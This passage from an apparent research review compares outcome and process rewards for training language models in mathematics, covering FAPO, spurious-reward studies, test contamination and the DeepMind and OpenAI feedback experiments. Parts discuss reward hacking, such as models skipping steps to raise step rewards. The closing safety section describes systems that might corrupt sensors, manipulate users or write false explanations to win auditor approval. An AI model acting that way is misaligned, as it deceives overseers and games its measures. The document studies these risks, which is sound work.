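In a trial run, Ding and colleagues gave right answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than under the answer-only reward, but reached higher accuracy on AIME 2024 by the end. They conclude that flawed solutions help a weak model move towards right answers, but hold it back once it can produce sound solutions.

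Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO) uses three rewards: 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which here is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. Training therefore reinforces flawed solutions when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and discourages them when the reverse is true.

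The table shows the advantages for two invented groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | Reward | Sound | Right but flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Answer only | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| | FAPO | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Answer only | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The switch happens separately for each problem, so the developer doesn't have to schedule it. A larger penalty makes it happen earlier. Ding and colleagues tried three settings with the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.1 under the answer-only reward. It scored 34.6 when the switch required twice as many sound solutions as wrong answers, 36.8 when it required equal numbers, and 39.6 when it required half as many. The earliest switch worked best, so any benefit from rewarding flawed solutions seems to be brief.

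To detect flawed solutions with little compute, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from Qwen3-32B. A detector that outputs only yes or no can be right by guessing, which would make its own verdicts false positives. They therefore also trained it to identify the first faulty step, and reduced its reward in proportion to the distance from the labelled step. If the error is in step 4 of 10 and the detector picks step 7, its reward is 0.7 instead of 1.

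With Qwen2.5-32B as the solver, FAPO raised accuracy on every benchmark they report:

| | Answer only | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025, % correct | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, % correct | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| AIME 2024, % of right answers flawed | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025, % of right answers flawed | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, % of right answers flawed | 45.7 | 42.0 |

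GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, which a model can often get right by elimination or luck. That probably explains why the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is so high there and fell so little.

The measurement of flawed shares is also circular, because Qwen3-32B both provided the detector's training labels and judged the results. Ding and colleagues also read 20 solutions with correct answers per model and benchmark by hand. They found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions after answer-only training and 9 of 60 after FAPO. This difference is in the same direction as the one Qwen3-32B found, but the sample is too small to confirm the size of the effect. The accuracy gains are a firmer result because they don't depend on a judge.

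### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that roughly a third of right answers can rest on flawed reasoning, at least for small models, and that penalising such reasoning also produced more right answers. This is evidence that checking the reasoning need not reduce accuracy. In both studies, though, the solver also received information from a stronger model, so neither separates the effect of penalising flawed reasoning from the effect of that information.

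Yuan and colleagues treat flawed solutions that reach the correct answer as reward hacking and lower their score from the start, whereas Ding and colleagues consider them a useful stage for a model that can't yet do better. The rubric reward may avoid part of this disagreement, since a flawed solution with some good steps still earns partial credit.

Ding and colleagues also found that a reward for reasoning can produce jumps much like miracle steps. When they rewarded each solution by the proportion of its steps that came before the first error, the model began to leave out uncertain steps. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

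Neither study examined whether the model had chosen a particular concept. FAPO penalises only errors, so it should give Solution C to the fraction problem full marks, as should the rubrics.

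## Reuse of methods the model already had

Rubrics and penalties for flawed reasoning change which solutions training favours, but they don't show whether answer-only training teaches a model new methods or makes it use existing ones more often. One way to investigate this is to decide each reward by coin toss. A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so if the model still gets better at mathematics, the improvement must come largely from what it had already learned.

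### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards of this kind. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
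| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This is odd, because random rewards raise the probability of any given solution as often as they lower it, so their effects should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Once training has moved a token's probability by a set fraction, say 20%, from its value when the model wrote the rollout, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further in the same direction. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out how this affects tokens with different probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping resists movement past either. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Since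 no probability can exceed 1, clipping never limits this token's rise, but it still resists a large fall. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions as Python code, even though they can't run it. False rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%, and these models tend to be more accurate when they write this way. The same process could entrench a bad habit. If a model usually simplified fractions by striking out exponents, random rewards could make it do so more often.

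False rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing training methods on several model families and including a false reward as a control. Gao and colleagues include a random-reward control in their study of concept training.

The starting score also affects how large the gains look. The same group's post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised tests, and argue that the papers understated the models' starting scores.

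Wu and colleagues found a likely reason. The base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation. Training mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the level it had already reached without the template. So even the gain from correct rewards on this test is weak evidence that the model learned new mathematics.

### Training on a single problem

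In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the correct-answer reward but trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated throughout.

In the problem, wind pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What wind speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet?

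Substituting the given values into P = kAV³ gives 4 = k × 2 × 512, so k = 1/256. Then V³ = 32 × 256 / 4 = 2,048, and V is about 12.7. The answer key lists 12.8.

Before training, the model could already do nearly all of this. It usually reached the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of its 128 sampled answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Only 6% were 12.8, the slightly inaccurate answer in the key.

Training on this problem alone, or on one other alone, raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to about 74%, as much as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included both. Almost every problem that Wang and colleagues tried on its own raised the score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward. Training on a problem from one subject also improved performance in others. For example, training on a geometry problem often improved algebra and number theory.

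One geometry problem can't teach a model number theory, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge behind these gains. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain, both from the full training set and from some of the single problems, to the model learning to format its answers correctly. When they trained the model with no reward for answers, only a term that encourages varied output, its score still rose by 27 points.

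The model reached nearly 100% on its one training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand. By the end, its solutions to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with long passages of gibberish in several languages, while its solutions to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

Wang and colleagues also found substantial gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the effect isn't limited to one model family. On these tests, with a model already trained heavily on mathematics, the other thousand or so problems added almost no measurable gain. This doesn't rule out that a larger training set can sometimes teach a model something new.

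### Remembered test problems

If the test problems were in the model's original training text, false rewards could be helping it recall the answers. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. For example, from "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7.

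The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5. Many pass@k comparisons of base and trained models used Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2024, so the result for that test affects them too.

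Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it can't have seen, randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, and its average score passed what it had scored before this training when only the best of 16 tries at each problem counted. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

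Wu and colleagues conclude that false rewards produce gains because the model remembers the problems. But their new test differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It uses long decimal arithmetic, which leaves little room for choosing a good method or a better layout, so random rewards might strengthen a useful habit without improving scores there. The correct reward also depended on how close the answer came to the true value, because the model would almost never have matched it exactly.

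Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. During training on wrong answers, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the text as a whole became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. This is consistent with the idea that Qwen was retrieving stored answers.

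Yan and colleagues treated problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before the false-reward training and right afterwards. To locate the retrieval, they restored the original weights in part of three middle layers. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench problems didn't change.

That selection isn't a reliable way to find leaked problems, because a model that had only improved its formatting would also turn wrong answers into right ones. Yan and colleagues chose the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked because the base model got them wrong, yet it later scored 78% on them, so its earlier failures were probably often bad luck. They also count the Minerva test as contaminated, but when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only 0.4% of the problems.

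A later experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a better idea of the effect's size. They weakened 50 neurons linked to recall, but only on problems where a detector found signs of leakage. Of 128 MATH-500 answers that had become correct after training, 19 became wrong again and 109 stayed correct, so some of the gain depended on this mechanism. Results on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change. All of this evidence comes from models trained on false rewards, and correct rewards may have different effects.

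### Random rewards on new problems

Remembering the test problems can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes help on problems written after the model was trained. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic word problems and OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies saved at many points during its training.

Early in that training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of the main stage of text prediction, accuracy before rewards was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. The developers then switched to a mixture of better and more task-focused text. Shortly afterward, accuracy before rewards was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

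The eight runs varied widely, and the four that ended between 59% and 77.5% accounted for the average gain. The effect also varied across 12 copies from this later stage, with average changes under random rewards ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a number at the end. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, yet accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to write in a mathematical style, which some sequences of random rewards then happened to strengthen.

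This is good evidence that training can bring out an ability the model already had, without teaching a new one. Mao and colleagues caution that the model may only have become better at producing answers it could already work out, which wouldn't show that it handles equivalent questions consistently.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives another explanation, that random rewards harm a strong model less because fewer of its solutions are wrong, so fewer wrong ones are rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two copies of OLMo-2, one from just before the change of text and one from just after, on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The later copy gained more on average, 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of solutions and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. Since both copies trained on the same solutions, the quality of the solutions can't explain the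 difference.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues against memory as the cause, because its training problems don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. But some of those problems come from AMC and AIME, and Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete many AMC problems and some AIME ones. Even if the model had never seen the training problems, it could still have remembered the test problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

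The dispute over why false rewards work matters less for concepts than the gap in results between false and correct rewards. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gap is small, so a gain there can't show that the answer reward taught the model anything. For OLMo-2 at the end of its main training stage, the gap is 75 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on knowing which answers were right. The method still may not have been new, because the model already solved 2.5% of the problems and the reward could have strengthened whatever it did on those. Zhang and colleagues' models, trained from scratch on known problems, are better evidence of gains beyond the original training.

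### Small edits that break a familiar method

A model that understands a method should notice when it no longer applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, using equally small edits. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one.

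In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 blocks of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present one at a time, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still form a block, now with the second presenter in the middle. Only two of the six possible presenting orders meet this condition, so the probability is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36.

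Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three people had to be sitting together, but then answered 1/12, as if the order didn't matter. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of the ten wrong attempts made this mistake. So the model could use the right method, but it sometimes went back to the familiar one.

Some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
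|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but pattern reuse explains only part of the drop, because many of these problems also need more advanced mathematics. To separate the two causes, Huang, Guo and colleagues read 20 errors each by o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. Some of these errors are closer to careless reading than to a missing concept. When one edit changed "find all integer values" to "find the smallest", o1-mini solved the equation correctly but sometimes still listed both solutions, 10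 and 13.

Showing a model the original problem and its solution corrected some errors and caused others. For the large commercial models, it corrected 24% to 40% of the errors on hard edits but added new errors equal to 18% to 40% of the original error count. The solution contained useful mathematics, but it also led the models to copy a method that no longer worked.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in models trained to reason at length. In the classic rabbit-breeding problem, the number of rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence. One of the paper's puzzles makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and worked out the Fibonacci sequence.

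One study compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 84 altered mathematics problems. On the altered AIME problems, QwQ-32B was right in 42.5% of attempts and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 45.8%. On the altered MATH-500 problems, the figures were 34.8% and 40.9%. The gaps widened to 10 and 8 percentage points, respectively, among attempts whose early reasoning reflected the changed conditions. QwQ-32B's early reasoning reflected those conditions slightly more often, so its difficulty seems to have been in applying them.

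These differences are close to the margins of error, and the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Huang, Guo and colleagues directly compared a model before and after answer-only training, so their results can't show whether that training causes, reduces or has no effect on pattern reuse. In *MATH-Perturb*, the three models that reason at length kept the largest shares of their original accuracy, between 82% and 85%, which is some evidence that such training doesn't make models rigid. A much better test would be to give the simple and hard edits to both a base model and its trained copy.

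All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The testing method is still usable, but the error rates are out of date because current models are far stronger.

### Measurements inside the model

Training could also change how a model represents mathematics before it changes the model's answers. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at every layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the text from these activations without changing the model.

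Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, probed 13 copies of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B, saved every 200 steps during answer-rewarded training. They took correct solutions to school word problems and put a mistake into an early step, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. The model then wrote the rest of the solution, and they used a probe to predict from the activations at a later step whether the solution contained a planted mistake.

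The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 copies, a range no larger than the measurement error. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. Meanwhile, the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

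To check that their method could detect change, Bangera and Gupta trained another probe to distinguish copies of the model from early and late in training. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changes which answers the model gives, but not how it internally represents a reasoning mistake.

That is a reasonable reading of these probes, but the model may still have learned concepts. The probes detect planted arithmetic errors, such as 3 being added to a number. A model could learn when the sum-of-cubes identity applies without changing how it represents those errors. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. If training taught the model to use information about errors that it hadn't used before, its reasoning would improve while the probe's score stayed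 the same.

The signal also had little room to improve, since the probes scored about 0.98 at the best layer in a larger sample. There may have been little learning to find, too, as accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on 128 problems that need little more than basic arithmetic. The first saved copy already had 200 steps of training, so any earlier change can't be measured. Without a copy from before training, the rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9% can't prove that the knowledge was already there, although Bangera and Gupta take it as proof.

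In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) did have access to the model from before GRPO training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 school word problems, rewarding correct answers and good formatting. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. They tracked 18 "concepts", each a group of related words for an operation, a unit of measurement or something that often appears in the problems.

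For each concept, the researchers collected the model's activations at the concept's words in many sentences. They treated each set of activations as an arrow and found the average direction, the widest angle between any arrow and that average, and the lengths of the shortest and longest arrows. These measurements define a region, which they call a capsule. A narrower capsule means the model represents the word more uniformly across sentences.

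Most capsules hardly changed. The clearest exception was "minute", whose capsule at one late layer narrowed from about 73 degrees to 66. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that training sharpened a few particular concepts. However, a capsule's width depends entirely on its most distant arrow, so a single unusual sentence could account for the change. And with 90 capsules tracked (18 concepts at five layers), one or two are likely to move noticeably by chance.

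The capsules don't separate the concepts well either. In a balanced test on this model, about 61% of the examples inside a mathematical concept's capsule belonged to that concept, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even a perfect capsule for "minute" would show only how the model represents the word, not whether the model knows to convert minutes to hours before multiplying by a speed in miles per hour, which is the kind of concept use a word problem tests.

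## The first comparisons of outcome and process feedback

Paying people to read a model's solutions is a more direct way to check its reasoning than measuring its activations. DeepMind did this in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, in the first large comparisons of feedback on answers with feedback on steps. Current models easily solve most of the problems they used, so the error rates from both experiments are out of date, but later work on step rewards still uses the terms, data and safety arguments of that period.

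### Two kinds of error on school word problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. *Trace error* is the share of right answers whose written solution contains a wrong step.

To measure trace error, two annotators read each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. They marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach a correct solution. Of the 91 people who applied to be annotators, 21 passed the qualifying test.

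One faulty solution was to a problem about a boat that takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet it travels. The model correctly found that the boat travelled 80 feet, but then wrote that it had taken on 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres. It still gave the correct final answer, 16.

Uesato and colleagues compared two main ways of training. In *imitation*, the model learned to reproduce the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, which counts as process feedback because people supplied every step. In *answer-only reinforcement learning*, a model that had seen five worked examples wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Unlike GRPO, this method does not directly make wrong solutions less likely.

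At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and one of three methods chose among them. Majority voting takes the most common answer. The other two score each solution with a reward model and choose the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. An *outcome reward model* learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. The process reward model learned from 9,856 human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. In some runs, the reward models also chose the solutions or steps that the solver trained on.

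| Training | Chosen by | Trace error, % | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Imitation, then answer-only | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Answer-only | Outcome model | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Imitation | Outcome model | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitation | Process model | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
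| Imitation, then answer-only | Outcome model | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Imitation, then process model's scores | Process model | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

The lower figure in each range counts a solution as faulty only if both annotators did, and the higher figure if either did.

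Imitation and answer-only training gave almost the same final-answer error with majority voting, but trace error was much higher after answer-only training. Uesato and colleagues conclude that answer feedback is the more efficient choice if only the answer matters, since it needs a few tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. They found that low trace error required process feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

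Their evidence for the second option is that trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome model's scores replaced the answer check in training. But this fall depends on how one counts faulty solutions. If a solution counts as faulty only when both annotators say so, the rates are 2.1% and 2.6%, about four and five solutions out of 200. The annotators often disagreed about solutions with right answers, and one marked a solution as faulty because of a blank line. The advantage of imitation over answer-only training is better supported, because it appears at both ends of the ranges.

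### How outcome labels can teach a model to check steps

The outcome reward model was trained only on outcome labels, but its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels (77%).

Timing probably explains part of this. Suppose a solution has six steps and goes wrong at the fifth. Its outcome label is "incorrect" at every step, while its step labels are "correct" for the first four. A model scores the second step before the mistake appears, so it will tend to predict "correct", which matches the step label.

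But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern at the last step, where the two labels differ only for false positives. They suggest that learning what a correct step looks like is easier for a model than working out the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested whether outcome models use the steps at all in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. When they replaced a solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the models' accuracy dropped sharply.

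Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers, as in GSM8K. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, made this condition precise. They trained a judge that writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict on each step and on the answer, but they rewarded only the verdict on the answer. They prove that

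information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

where the left side is how much the judge's written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct. U is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right before the judge starts reasoning, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its rate of wrong verdicts on answers, and L is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if one knew which steps were correct. All are in bits.

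For example, suppose half of the solutions are sound and all of those reach the right answer. The judge can tell nothing at a glance and misjudges 10% of answers. If 10% of the unsound solutions reach the right answer by luck, the bound is 0.99 − 0.47 − 0.23 = 0.29 bits. If 30% do, the bound is 0.93 − 0.47 − 0.44 = 0.02 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

Fan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, which raised its F1 score for finding the first wrong step from 63.8 to 77.7. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging answers, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it may have learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution fails.

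### Choosing among finished solutions to harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved the comparison to the harder MATH problems and collected far more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model built from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. The labellers could see the correct answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

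Lightman and colleagues concentrated on labelling "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, because a reward model learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. These solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, so each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. They retrained the model and chose new solutions over ten rounds. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that selecting solutions in a similar way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

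Only 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K ended in the right answer, so the dataset contains few examples of the errors that checking the final answer misses.

The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of about 0.38. To test it, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the set now called MATH-500, and had each method choose one solution per problem. They repeated the test on 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the model's training data, with 100 solutions per question.

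| Selection method | MATH, % correct | New exams, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained these models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: whether each step was correct, whether the whole solution was sound, and whether the final answer was right. Soundness labels worked better than answer labels, which suggests that false positives had hurt the outcome model. Step labels worked better still, so marking where a mistake was also helped.

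They explain the benefit of locating mistakes in terms of *credit assignment*. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed is not very informative. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. This rules out an exponential penalty, but the factor could still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step solution could require 400 times as much data.

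Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and DeepMind's mainly to the number of labels. DeepMind had fewer than 10,000, and in the controlled experiment a small amount of process feedback worked about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

The solver was not trained on any of these scores. OpenAI used the step labels only to train the reward model, which then chose among finished solutions. Its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread as describing reinforcement learning because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Choosing among solutions is a less demanding test of a reward model than training a solver on its scores, because a fixed solver can't learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers later generated step labels automatically and used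 process reward models to provide rewards in training.

The advantage of step labels may also be specific to mathematics. Lee and colleagues used PRM800K to confirm the advantage in mathematics for reward models that output only a score. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the same type of reward model did about equally well with step labels and outcome labels. The step labels for those subjects came from a language model and were probably less accurate than those in PRM800K.

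Lee and colleagues also criticize process reward models for rejecting solutions that recover from an early mistake. They cite the 15% of solutions in a mathematics test that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Some of these are probably false positives, which a process reward model should reject.

### The safety case and its critics

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by the AI research organisation Ought, made the safety case for process feedback before either experiment. People can't specify everything they want from an AI system, so they reward a measurable proxy. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise the measurement by corrupting sensors or institutions than by doing what people wanted. If people instead approve each step because they understand why it makes sense, there is no outcome measure to game. Process feedback could also help with tasks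 whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as long-term policy.

Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that is rewarded for its users' total satisfaction and might therefore steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an "alignment tax", which gives competing developers a reason to avoid them. Lightman and colleagues also argued that developers might willingly adopt process feedback, because it improved performance in their experiment. They didn't know whether the improvement would hold outside mathematics.

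Ought had already conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure of performance. Readers of the essay asked why developers would resist the pressure to train this way. One objected that nobody knows the right process for many tasks. Another objected that people's limited time might be better spent specifying the desired outcome more carefully.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, objected that approving a system's written steps doesn't ensure they describe everything it does. A system trained to win an auditor's approval may learn to write persuasive explanations, including false ones the auditor can't check. Byrnes accepted that never rewarding a system for the real-world consequences of its actions would avoid one way of reinforcing power-seeking, but expected this to make advanced systems much less capable. Byrnes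 thought it might not make the models of 2023 any less capable, and might even improve them, so OpenAI's result isn't evidence against the expectation about advanced systems.

The experiments hardly tested the safety case, since neither gave a model a chance to tamper with anything. Uesato and colleagues also expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well improve the user's rating.

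### Valid steps and the intended concept

Neither experiment measured whether a solution used the intended concept. DeepMind's annotators looked only for mistakes, so they would have passed Solution C, which solves the fraction problem by multiplying everything out. OpenAI's labellers could mark a step neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion. These neutral labels might have recorded some doubts about the choice of method, but Lightman and colleagues then counted neutral steps as correct.

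The two experiments also did not measure whether a concept carried over to new problems. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH and found error rates of 63% to 68%, with no clear trend by type of feedback. That test and OpenAI's test on new exams checked only final answers. Neither team compared different-looking problems that shared a concept, or similar-looking problems that needed different methods.

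Lightman and colleagues published an example in which their reward model caught a misused method. The task involves factoring x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4, which splits into (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1). One solution correctly factored x⁴ + 4 into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) with the Sophie Germain identity, and the reward model approved it. Another treated x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares and wrote (x² + 2)(x² − 2), which equals x⁴ − 4, and the reward model flagged this step. The error is pattern reuse, like striking out the exponents in the fraction problem, but it led to a final answer of 0 instead of 10, so an answer check would have caught it too.

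## Step-level rewards inside reinforcement learning

An answer reward gives every step of a solution the same credit, whether or not the step deserves it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* used a language model to judge each step of about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. The judging model marked 18% of the steps in solutions with right answers as wrong, and 50% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers as correct. Half of the solutions with right answers had at least one step marked wrong.

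Scoring the steps could correct this, but once the scores become the reward, the solver can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

### Where step labels come from

Labelling steps by hand, as people did for PRM800K, is slow and expensive, so later work has mostly generated labels automatically.

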